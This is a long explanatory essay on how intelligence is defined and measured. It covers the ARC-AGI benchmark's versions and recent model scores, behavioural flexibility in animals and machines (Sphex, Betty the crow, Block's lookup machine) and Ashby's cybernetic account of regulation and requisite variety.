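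The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the test under the name ARC-AGI and has twice replaced it with a new version. Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, with rules that build on each other and symbols that the test-taker has to interpret. People need about 30 seconds for a version 1 task and about 300 for a version 2 task, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

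Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones and count for more.

The AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a good human player needs and a is the number the AI needs, with a limit on the credit for beating the human. If the human takes ten actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. This measures something close to Chollet's experience term, although an action that reveals a great deal counts the same as one that reveals nothing.

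The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the version 3 games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure isn't an average person's score. Version 1 had a less thorough human check, in which at least one of three people with high IQs solved each task. For version 2, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable.

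### From 20 per cent to 100 per cent

Machines performed poorly on version 1 for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in each new task. OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5 per cent with much more computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

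Scores fell with each new version but soon rose again. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of version 2 for 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). When version 3 came out, no leading model reached 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

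By late November, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A **harness** is the software that presents the game to a model and passes back its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The alternative, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

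| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, highest score | Version 3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Surprisingly, the best run with the standard harness cost more, at $26,098, and scored only 62.7 per cent. Asking Astra to reason less in the standard harness raised the cost further, because it then took more actions to finish a game. At medium effort, it scored 38.6 per cent and cost $48,090.

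Small teams have done well too. Entries in the 2026 competition had to run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won on version 2 with 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, and the research group Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for version 2, using four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. The entry compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit the hardware, then had independent agents write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design choices.

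### What does a high score show?

ARC limits the examples in each task but not what a model learned beforehand. In Chollet's formula, everything a model knows before the test belongs to its starting state, but only knowledge that helps with the task counts as priors. Having read a million legal judgments, for example, doesn't help a model solve grid puzzles. If a model has already solved a million similar puzzles, it has a large advantage, and its score is weaker evidence of how efficiently it learns.

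There is good evidence that models had practised for versions 1 and 2. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training tasks. Google's Gemini 3 was given a version of the test with numbers in place of colours, and wasn't told that it came from ARC or which number meant which colour, but it used ARC's colour scheme in its reasoning. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a company can ask a model to invent more tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until millions of examples cover almost everything the test might contain. It believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Gemini's use of the colour scheme shows that it had learned from ARC data, but not how much of its score depended on this.

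Version 3 is harder to prepare for because only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are deliberately different. Its official leaderboard is meant for models without special preparation, but the foundation can discount only the preparation it knows about, and it has warned that developers could train on large numbers of similar games. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. It would be hard to do this from memory in private games, so the result is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this kind from very little experience. The result doesn't show how much experience with other games Astra needed first.

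The choice of harness raises the question of what counts as the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup had held back GPT-5.6 Sol by failing to preserve its reasoning. This complaint is fair, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they learn slowly. Memory can matter more than reasoning time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

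Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one designed at Duke University, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The researchers had built their harnesses while studying a few public games. By Chollet's standard, a memory that works for any task counts as part of the system, while strategies written for particular games count as the designers' priors.

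The test doesn't fix the amount of computation either. Chollet's 2019 formula measured efficiency in information and left computing time, energy and risk as possible additions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost, and the version 3 score counts actions. These measures can rank systems differently. One model might learn a game in ten moves using an enormous amount of computation, while another learns it in 30 moves for a few cents. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

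A few researchers impose the missing limits themselves. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on ARC's puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data if we exclude large language models and systems that use masses of synthetic puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* instead describes a program with core knowledge written into it and no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public version 2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Both systems score much lower than the leading models, but their scores are easier to interpret in Chollet's terms because we know roughly what each system started with.

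It is also unclear how well ARC measures intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, when its official score on version 3 was 7.8 per cent, so the score was a poor guide to what the model could do elsewhere. Chollet's side can reply with the foundation's argument, made in April 2026, that models with extended reasoning can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, as in mathematics. On this account, success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can adapt efficiently where it lacks such knowledge.

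### What Chollet and ARC Prize say now

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique could meaningfully approach ARC, but that is no longer true. Seven years later, in *ARC-AGI-3*, he and his colleagues credited reasoning models with some real fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They still thought the models' reasoning depended on knowledge of the field in a way that human reasoning does not, and that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" through highly efficient adaptation were well out of reach. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and call the remaining gap a moving target.

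The foundation considers version 3 beaten when a system matches human action efficiency across private games it has not seen before. Within eight months, models' scores rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent on the private games used for testing commercial models. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team now accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and gives recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as examples. The team plans to release version 4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

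Replacing a test once machines beat it is reasonable if the aim is to find out what they still can't do. But it makes the series less suitable as a fixed scale of intelligence, because each new version moves the zero point. Invention also fits awkwardly into the 2019 definition. A new idea could be treated as the solution to a task with very high generalisation difficulty, but the formula measures learning to perform a given task, and inventors often have to find the task first. The designers of version 4 will also need to specify what counts as invention if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't.

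### Weak hypotheses, good imitations and a wide range of inputs

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett agrees with Chollet that the shortest explanation of past data needn't generalise best. He recommends choosing the weakest sufficient hypothesis, meaning the one that covers the most possible cases while getting the known cases right. Suppose a robot has found the hall dusty on Monday and Tuesday mornings and clean on Monday afternoon. "Dusty on weekday mornings" covers five of the week's 14 half-days, and "dusty every morning" covers seven. Both fit what the robot has found, so Bennett would choose the second. "Always dusty" is weaker still but gets Monday afternoon wrong.

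Bennett favours weaker hypotheses because they agree with more of the tasks the robot might face. He proved that if all tasks are equally likely, no other rule does at least as well as choosing the weakest hypothesis on every task and better on some. In experiments on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. But the result depends on which hypotheses the robot can express. "Dusty at any time except Monday afternoon" fits everything the robot has seen and covers 13 half-days, so the robot would choose it if its vocabulary allowed it. Bennett avoids weighting tasks by simplicity, but a person or a process such as evolution still has to supply the vocabulary.

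*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. For example, someone who sees that a horse is a means of transport might, by analogy, come up with a car. To measure this ability, Ng uses human or automated judges, who score each example between 0 and 1. A system is **ε-intelligent** for a concept if, for every judge, the average scores of the original and new examples differ by at most ε. Suppose two judges give real Studio Ghibli images average scores of 0.92 and 0.90, and give a model's imitations 0.88 and 0.75. The differences are 0.04 and 0.15, so the model is ε-intelligent for ε = 0.15 but not for ε = 0.10.

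Ng deliberately separates the quality of the result from the efficiency of learning. A language model with frozen parameters can count as highly intelligent even if it can't learn anything more, and Chollet's measure describes a separate ability to adapt as the relevant concepts change. This avoids the odd result that a system with nothing left to learn scores zero. However, Ng's definition is too broad. Ng accepts systems that rely on memory, and even a species that reproduces. A photocopier that returned the original Ghibli images would pass with ε equal to zero, because no judge could give identical pictures different scores. To exclude it, Ng would need to require some novelty, which brings back the problem of deciding how far a new example must go beyond the old ones.

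*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (June 2026) defines general intelligence by the range of sensory inputs to which a system responds successfully, taking into account how complex those inputs are and how evenly the system succeeds across them. This definition produces a partial order, in which some pairs of systems have no ranking. A robot that succeeds wherever another does, and also in dark rooms, ranks higher. If one robot is better in the dark and the other is better on carpets, neither need rank above the other. A partial order is more cautious than a single score, but the definition does not measure how quickly a system learns. A robot with a huge store of prepared responses could therefore rank above one that learns each new flat in minutes.

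The same work argues that an evaluator can judge a system reliably only if the two are similar enough in what they sense and how they interpret it. As they diverge, the evaluator's judgements become less accurate, until the evaluator can no longer recognise general intelligence from the behaviour it can observe. ARC would reach this limit sooner than most tests, because its designers keep only tasks that people can see, understand and solve.

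## Is flexible behaviour the mark of intelligence?

Chollet's formula scores how a system acquires a skill. Psychologists in an older tradition study what a person or animal does when the usual way of reaching a goal stops working.

### Fixed ends and varied means

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. Filings blocked by a card stay pressed against it, but Romeo climbs a wall or finds a way round it. He can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and reaches the magnet only by luck. James therefore took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" as the sign that a mind is present. This fits his wider view, described in *Introduction to William James*, that a knower is an actor with interests and not a mirror.

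James also discussed a harder case. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has cut off that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord has a mind of its own. The more modest conclusion is that simple machinery can reach the same end by more than one means.

One way to judge whether behaviour is varied enough to count as flexible is to ask whether a single mechanism explains all of it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that this is true of a thermostat, whose switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70. The frog is much closer to the thermostat than to Romeo, whose ladder, letters and bribes have no such mechanism in common. All they share is that they get him to Juliet, so it is hard to describe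 his behaviour without mentioning her.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget treated intelligence as a form of adaptation that combines two processes. In assimilation, a child treats something new like something familiar, for example by sucking a rattle. In accommodation, the child adjusts the familiar action to fit the new thing. When Piaget's son Laurent was seven months old, Piaget held a matchbox behind his own hand. Laurent hit the hand out of the way and took the box. He already knew how to hit things, but now he used hitting to get something else.

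Infants a little older than Laurent still make the A-not-B error. When they have found a toy under cover A several times and then see an adult hide it under cover B, they look under A. They want the toy and can lift either cover, but they repeat what worked before.

In 1985 the American psychologist Robert Sternberg widened the idea by defining intelligence as mental activity directed toward "purposive adaptation to, and selection and shaping of, real-world environments" that matter to a person's life. Someone with a noisy office might learn to concentrate (adaptation), persuade colleagues to be quieter (shaping) or find another job (selection). His definition covers more than Romeo's detours, because leaving a job can mean giving up one goal for another. It is also harder to test, since different environments matter to different people.

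### The wasp and the crow

The standard example of inflexible behaviour comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, comes out and pulls the cricket in. In an experiment published in 1879, the French naturalist Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to look around again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous among cognitive scientists, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

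Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to Fabre's account and found results that the usual story omits. In a second colony, the trick worked on the first wasp two or three times, then she seized the cricket by its antennae and took it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day Fabre tried a third place, where the trick worked every time. The Peckhams, also naturalists, repeated the test on an American *Sphex*, which eventually dragged her prey straight in too. Cognitive scientists got the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result although his apparent source gave it in the same paragraph. The simple version is still taught, and NC State's *Case Study* calls the wasp's behaviour "highly rigid and stereotypic".

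Keijzer adds that a wasp can have practical reasons for checking the burrow again. Even the wasp that Fabre fooled forty times found her cricket and brought it back each time, so she could adjust to where the cricket was even though she always repeated the inspection. The experiment shows that one step of the routine is rigid in some wasps, which is much less than people have taken it to show.

The New Caledonian crow is the usual contrast. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows, Betty and Abel, a straight wire and a hooked one. When Abel took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. The experimenters then supplied only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, while Abel got it once without bending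 the wire.

Betty was only one bird, and in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend plant stems when they make tools. Betty may have applied an existing habit to a new material. That would still be flexible, but it wouldn't show that she had worked out from scratch what a hook is for. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina argues that we shouldn't sort organisms into intelligent and rigid, because inborn tendencies and simple learning support flexible behaviour in complex ways, a view that fits both Betty and the wasps.

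### Three things that "flexible" can mean

*Flexibility*, a short text on what intelligence is, uses the word for three things: having a variety of goals, coping with new situations and dealing with obstacles to a plan. A system can be good at one and bad at the others, so they need separate tests.

To test whether a robot vacuum cleaner can change its means, we keep its goal the same and block its usual route. Suppose we shut the door from the hall to the bedroom but leave a way through the kitchen, then count how often the robot reaches the bedroom within five minutes. A robot that turns at random will sometimes get there too, so we test one for comparison. If the random robot succeeds in 3 attempts out of 20 and ours succeeds in 17, ours is doing more than turning at random.

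We can test whether a system can **change its goals** by keeping the environment the same and changing the value of an outcome. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and Adams then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with a drug that causes sickness. When the rats next had access to the lever, those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 carried on pressing. With enough practice, the action no longer depended on whether the rat wanted the result. We could test the robot in a similar way by asking for quiet while a baby sleeps and seeing whether it stops cleaning, even though the floor is still dusty.

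Giving up easily doesn't count as flexibility about goals. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) distinguishes trying another strategy for the same goal from the ways an attempt can properly end or continue, which include success, persistence and "coherent abandonment". A robot that drops its task every time it bumps into something changes goals often, but with very little coherence.

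To test whether a system can **cope with new conditions**, we change how the environment responds to its actions. We might polish the floor so that the robot slides past every place where it tries to stop, then measure how far its cleaning deteriorates and whether it recovers. (If we also count how much practice it needs, we are measuring something close to Chollet's learning efficiency.)

Baranski and Tani (2024), in *Life, uh, Finds a Way*, take this ability to its limit. They define **hyperadaptability** as the capacity to always find a solution, in finite time, to any physically solvable problem, and contrast it with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea of a system that keeps its state stable despite disturbances. Their example is a city dweller who has to cross rough country and ends up climbing, crawling and sliding. Their program searches through possible plans and, when part of a plan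 fails, avoids similar ones until it has tried the alternatives. They deliberately leave speed out of the definition. This makes the concept clear, but it also means that a robot that needs a thousand years to find the open kitchen door is as hyperadaptable as one that needs a minute.

All these tests are harder to interpret with animals. An animal that fails may be unable to solve the task or, as Legg and Hutter point out, may not have worked out what the task is.

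### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system's knowledge is insufficient when it doesn't know a complete procedure for solving a problem, and its resources are insufficient when it knows one but lacks the time or memory to use it. Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. In real time, tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. An open system can't refuse a task because of its content, or ignore new information that contradicts its beliefs. The robot faces these conditions if guests are due in ten minutes, someone has moved the furniture and the owner suddenly asks it to deal with some spilt flour.

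This is stricter than saying that every real system has limits, which is the starting point of Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". A limited system can still have all the knowledge and time it needs if it accepts only easy tasks. Wang rules this out by requiring openness.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of a single system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. Adaptation also refers to the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so Wang judges a decision by the experience the system had when it made it. If a cleaning robot has found most of the dust in the bedroom every morning for a month, starting there is adaptive even if all of today's dust is in the hall.

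According to Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an invariant ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is useful in between, where things change but not too fast.

The definition excludes a program that sorts lists, but it seems to include a cleaning robot that revises its map sensibly after every failure and never cleans anything. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think that Wang captures many key components of intelligence but that success at tasks should count for slightly more. I would make a stronger claim if the definition is meant to rank systems, because without success it gives no obvious way to compare two robots that both adapt. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, includes success by defining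 intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals" under the same shortages. That version answers the objection, but anyone who uses it has to say which goals count.

### Coelho Mollo: intelligence in behaviour alone

Wang's definition requires some knowledge of what happens inside a system. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, relies only on what it does, so as not to favour any species, any origin (evolved or built) or any kind of mechanism. On this account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

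- **general**, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- **flexible**, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain;
- **goal-directed**, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- **adaptive**, or able to change appropriately in the light of past interactions.

Coelho Mollo offers this as a working description that scientists can use to pick out systems worth studying together, not as a strict definition. Systems can be more or less intelligent, but below some vague threshold they don't count as intelligent at all. Some researchers would call bacteria slightly intelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that this adds little to saying that bacteria have cognition, which is a broader and less demanding notion. Deep Blue falls short because its behaviour is rational only in chess.

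The description leads directly to tests, including those with the door and the polished floor. Its weak point is the word "appropriate", which occurs in some form in all four conditions. Whether behaviour is appropriate depends on the system's goal, so applying the description raises the long-standing difficulty of inferring both a goal and an ability from the same behaviour.

### Getting the prediction right

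Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, argue that organisms need more than flexibility. They describe biological intelligence as adaptive control, which depends on predictions that are accurate in the particular situation. Simple control needs only feedback. For example, a mammal's brain compares body temperature with a set level, and the body shivers or sweats to reduce the difference. But reacting can be too slow or use too many resources, so it helps to predict.

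Rats in a Y-shaped maze show how this saves effort. At first they run down both arms to look for food. Later they pause at the junction, and cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active as if the rats were already running ahead. Trying out a route this way uses less energy than running down the wrong arm.

Poth and colleagues divide accuracy into **trueness**, how close predictions are on average to the real value, and **precision**, how close they are to each other. Suppose the robot's trip to the kitchen takes 60 seconds. Predictions of 20, 60 and 100 seconds have high trueness because they average 60, but they are imprecise. Predictions of 89, 90 and 91 seconds are precise, but their average is 30 seconds too high. An intelligent animal also has to transfer accurate predictions from one context to another. On their account, a crow recognises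 the general pattern of food that is out of reach but retrievable with a tool, then applies it to a particular wire and tube.

This explains why generality isn't enough, since a prediction vague enough to hold everywhere is useless for deciding where to put a beak. Accuracy isn't enough either. Poth and colleagues describe a tick that lets go of its plant when it detects a chemical given off by mammals, and lands on an animal often enough for ticks to survive. The tick's prediction is good, but nothing in the example suggests that the tick could use it for anything else. The account fits machines less well than animals. For an organism, being well adapted means being likely to survive and reproduce. Poth and colleagues extend this to machines that persist and replicate or spread information, but a vacuum cleaner can do its job perfectly without replicating or spreading information.

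### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no definition of intelligence based only on behaviour can be right. He first improved the Turing test by removing the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to his simple program that imitated a psychiatrist. Block then considered the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. People who are paralysed or pretend to be stupid still count as intelligent on this view, because they have the capacity even when they don't show it.

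Suppose a conversation lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time. A vast team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

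The machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the definition is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems to be a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but who is only copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block accepts that beings with mental processes quite different from ours, such as Martians, could be intelligent. He claims only that looking up stored answers is too simple a process, and admits that he can't say exactly what a richer one would need.

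### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block took seriously the objection that the machine would be too large to build, and he estimated how many conversations it would have to store. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine needs a list of about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

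Block suggests saving space with a branching tree that stores one reply to each possible remark, but if the person makes 50 of the 100 remarks, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Storing each reply in a single atom would use up all the atoms in the universe by the person's sixth remark. Block also suggests using a vocabulary of only 850 words, or combining a smaller tree with tricks like Weizenbaum's, but he concedes that such savings only delay the combinatorial explosion.

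His main reply is that the machine only needs to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, one conceivable exception refutes the definition, whether or not anyone could build it. He is right, so pointing to the size of the table doesn't defend a behavioural definition of what intelligence *is*. A defender would do better to deny that the machine is an exception. *Behaviorism and psychologism* does this by arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

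The size of the table does answer the objection to Coelho Mollo's description, which is meant to work for actual systems and realistic future ones. It also explains why behaviour is usually such good evidence of intelligence. No real system can store an answer to everything, so one that copes with a wide enough range of surprises must be doing something other than looking up answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion, and Dennett proposed adding the requirement to the definition. Block replied, correctly, that this would be a condition on inner processes, which is what he had been arguing for, but it is a modest condition that Coelho Mollo's opponents and allies could both accept.

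The reply from physical impossibility fails when the test is small. If the robot's flat has 16 squares, each clean or dirty, and the robot can be on any of them, there are 1,048,576 situations. Adding a door that can be open or shut doubles this to about two million. A cheap memory chip can hold the best action for each situation, and a robot using it will take the kitchen route whenever the door is shut. This robot passes the test for changing means, but by Wang's standard it has no intelligence because its ability never changes.

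Such a table becomes impossible once the right action depends on the robot's whole past. Even a robot whose only sensor is a bumper that reports "hit" or "no hit" has about 10⁹⁰ possible histories after 300 steps. A tester who can't look inside the robot therefore has to run long trials and introduce changes that its designers couldn't have listed in advance, such as the polished floor.

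## What does it mean to define intelligence by the regulation of reachable futures?

A **trajectory-based definition** treats intelligence as a system's control over which future trajectories are reachable or likely. It starts from the system's effect on its surroundings. A robot that looks up the route to the kitchen in a table has the same effect on the flat as one that works out the route itself. This wording states what several related proposals have in common. Ross Ashby, Joseph Chen and Blaise Agüera y Arcas all contributed to the idea, but none of them defined intelligence in exactly these words, and Ashby's main contribution was a general theory of regulation.

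### What a sailor can reach and what is likely

Suppose a sailor has four hours until dark. North Bay harbour is five miles upwind, and South Bay harbour is six miles downwind. Her boat makes four miles an hour downwind but only two upwind, where it has to zigzag.

The state at any moment, x, includes the boat's position, its condition and the time left. The **state space** is the set of all possible states, and a trajectory τ is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on until dark. The **reachable set** contains the states or trajectories that the sailor can bring about from x₀ within the stated time. North Bay is two and a half hours away and South Bay is one and a half, so she can reach either.

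The reachable set describes what she could do. To describe the effect of what she actually does, we also need the **passive baseline**, P₀(τ), the probability of each trajectory if she didn't intervene. Suppose not intervening means lowering the sail and drifting, and a drifting boat has a 2 per cent chance of being in South Bay at dark. If her policy π is to sail there, the probability Pπ of trajectories ending in South Bay might rise to 95 per cent.

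A novice in the same boat could move the sail and tiller in the same ways, and so has the same reachable set, but might get to South Bay only 40 per cent of the time. The two sailors differ in their policies. A faster boat would add distant harbours to the reachable set without making either sailor more intelligent. This is Patel's objection about power again, and the fairest response is still to compare sailors in the same boat.

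### Narrowing the future and keeping it open

"Regulating" reachable futures can mean narrowing them toward a target, as the sailor does when she heads for South Bay. It can also mean protecting or widening the range of futures that stay reachable.

Suppose she hasn't decided on a harbour and lets the boat drift downwind for an hour at two miles an hour. North Bay is now seven miles away, which would take three and a half hours. She has only three hours left, so she can no longer reach it, even though she never decided against it. If she had spent the hour sailing upwind instead, North Bay would be an hour and a half away and South Bay two hours away, so she could still choose between them. She could also widen her options by mending a torn sail. If that raised her upwind speed to three miles an hour, in four hours she could get 12 miles upwind instead of eight.

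The two aims eventually conflict. Once the sailor ties up in South Bay at dusk, she can't reach North Bay that night. A sailor who cared only about keeping both harbours reachable might still be at sea when it got dark. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is higher when an agent narrows the range of futures, while measures that use entropy or empowerment are higher when it keeps futures open. Defining intelligence only as "control over futures" leaves unclear which aim is meant.

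### Ashby's mouse and the bounds of survival

Ashby gave regulation an exact form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His example is a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse can be in many states, M₁ to Mₙ, which differ in its posture, its temperature and whether it has one ear or two. Only some of these states, M₁ to Mₖ, count as a "living mouse", and they exclude those where the mouse is in four pieces. If the mouse always survives the cat, it ends in a living state whichever living state it starts in.

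Ashby described the living states of most organisms by **essential variables**, such as body temperature, that have to stay within limits. Later researchers call staying within these limits **viability**. It differs from maximising a score because a mouse at a comfortable temperature gains nothing from being closer to the middle of the range. Viability also depends on the whole trajectory. A boat that capsizes at noon and washes into South Bay, its destination, at dusk has reached the right place, but its crew hasn't stayed within survivable limits.

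*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition of a good regulator. An observer chooses a **good set** of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves that part once it is in it. Being in a good state now isn't enough, since a boat with a slow leak and no pump may be afloat now but will eventually sink.

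*Polyphonic Intelligence* (Shaw, 2026) uses viability to describe a mind's internal workings. Its proposed system maintains several competing explanations of the same data, and succeeds if they remain coherent and adaptable together, even if they never converge on a single best answer. This might help when the world changes, because an explanation that was previously second-best may become the right one.

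Viability, however, is far too broad a definition of intelligence. Ashby counted a tortoise's shell as a regulator because it reduces all sorts of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. He contrasted it with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to see each thrust coming and parry it. The tortoise and the fencer both keep their essential variables within limits, and natural selection favours both methods, but only the fencer's method looks like intelligence.

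### Only variety can destroy variety

The fencer needs enough different parries, and Ashby turned this into the **law of requisite variety**, which he introduced as a game. One player, D, picks a disturbance. The other, R, sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. In the sailor's case, a gust may push the bow 10 degrees to the left or right, or there may be no gust. She can steer right, hold the tiller still or steer left.

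| | Steer right | Hold | Steer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gust pushes left** | on course | 10° left | 20° left |
| **No gust** | 10° right | on course | 10° left |
| **Gust pushes right** | 20° right | 10° right | on course |

With all three responses she can always stay on course. If the tiller jams so that she can only hold it or steer right, she can't correct a push to the right, and she can at best limit the outcomes to two, "on course" and "10° right". If she can only hold, the three rows lead to three different outcomes.

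Ashby proved the general rule for tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column. If there are r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. If we measure variety in bits, the rule becomes

**V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)**

Eight possible disturbances amount to three bits of variety and two responses to one bit, so at least two bits, or four different outcomes, must remain. Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how much variety it can remove. For example, a sailor with a perfect set of responses still fails if she can't tell which way the gust is pushing.

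A controller can sometimes manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances, because the surroundings may absorb some of the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this point to correct a common short form of the law, which says that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet this is usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison. Ashby had already allowed for such cases by lowering the minimum by log k when an outcome can occur up to k times in a column. Similarly, a sailor needs fewer responses if the boat straightens itself after small gusts.

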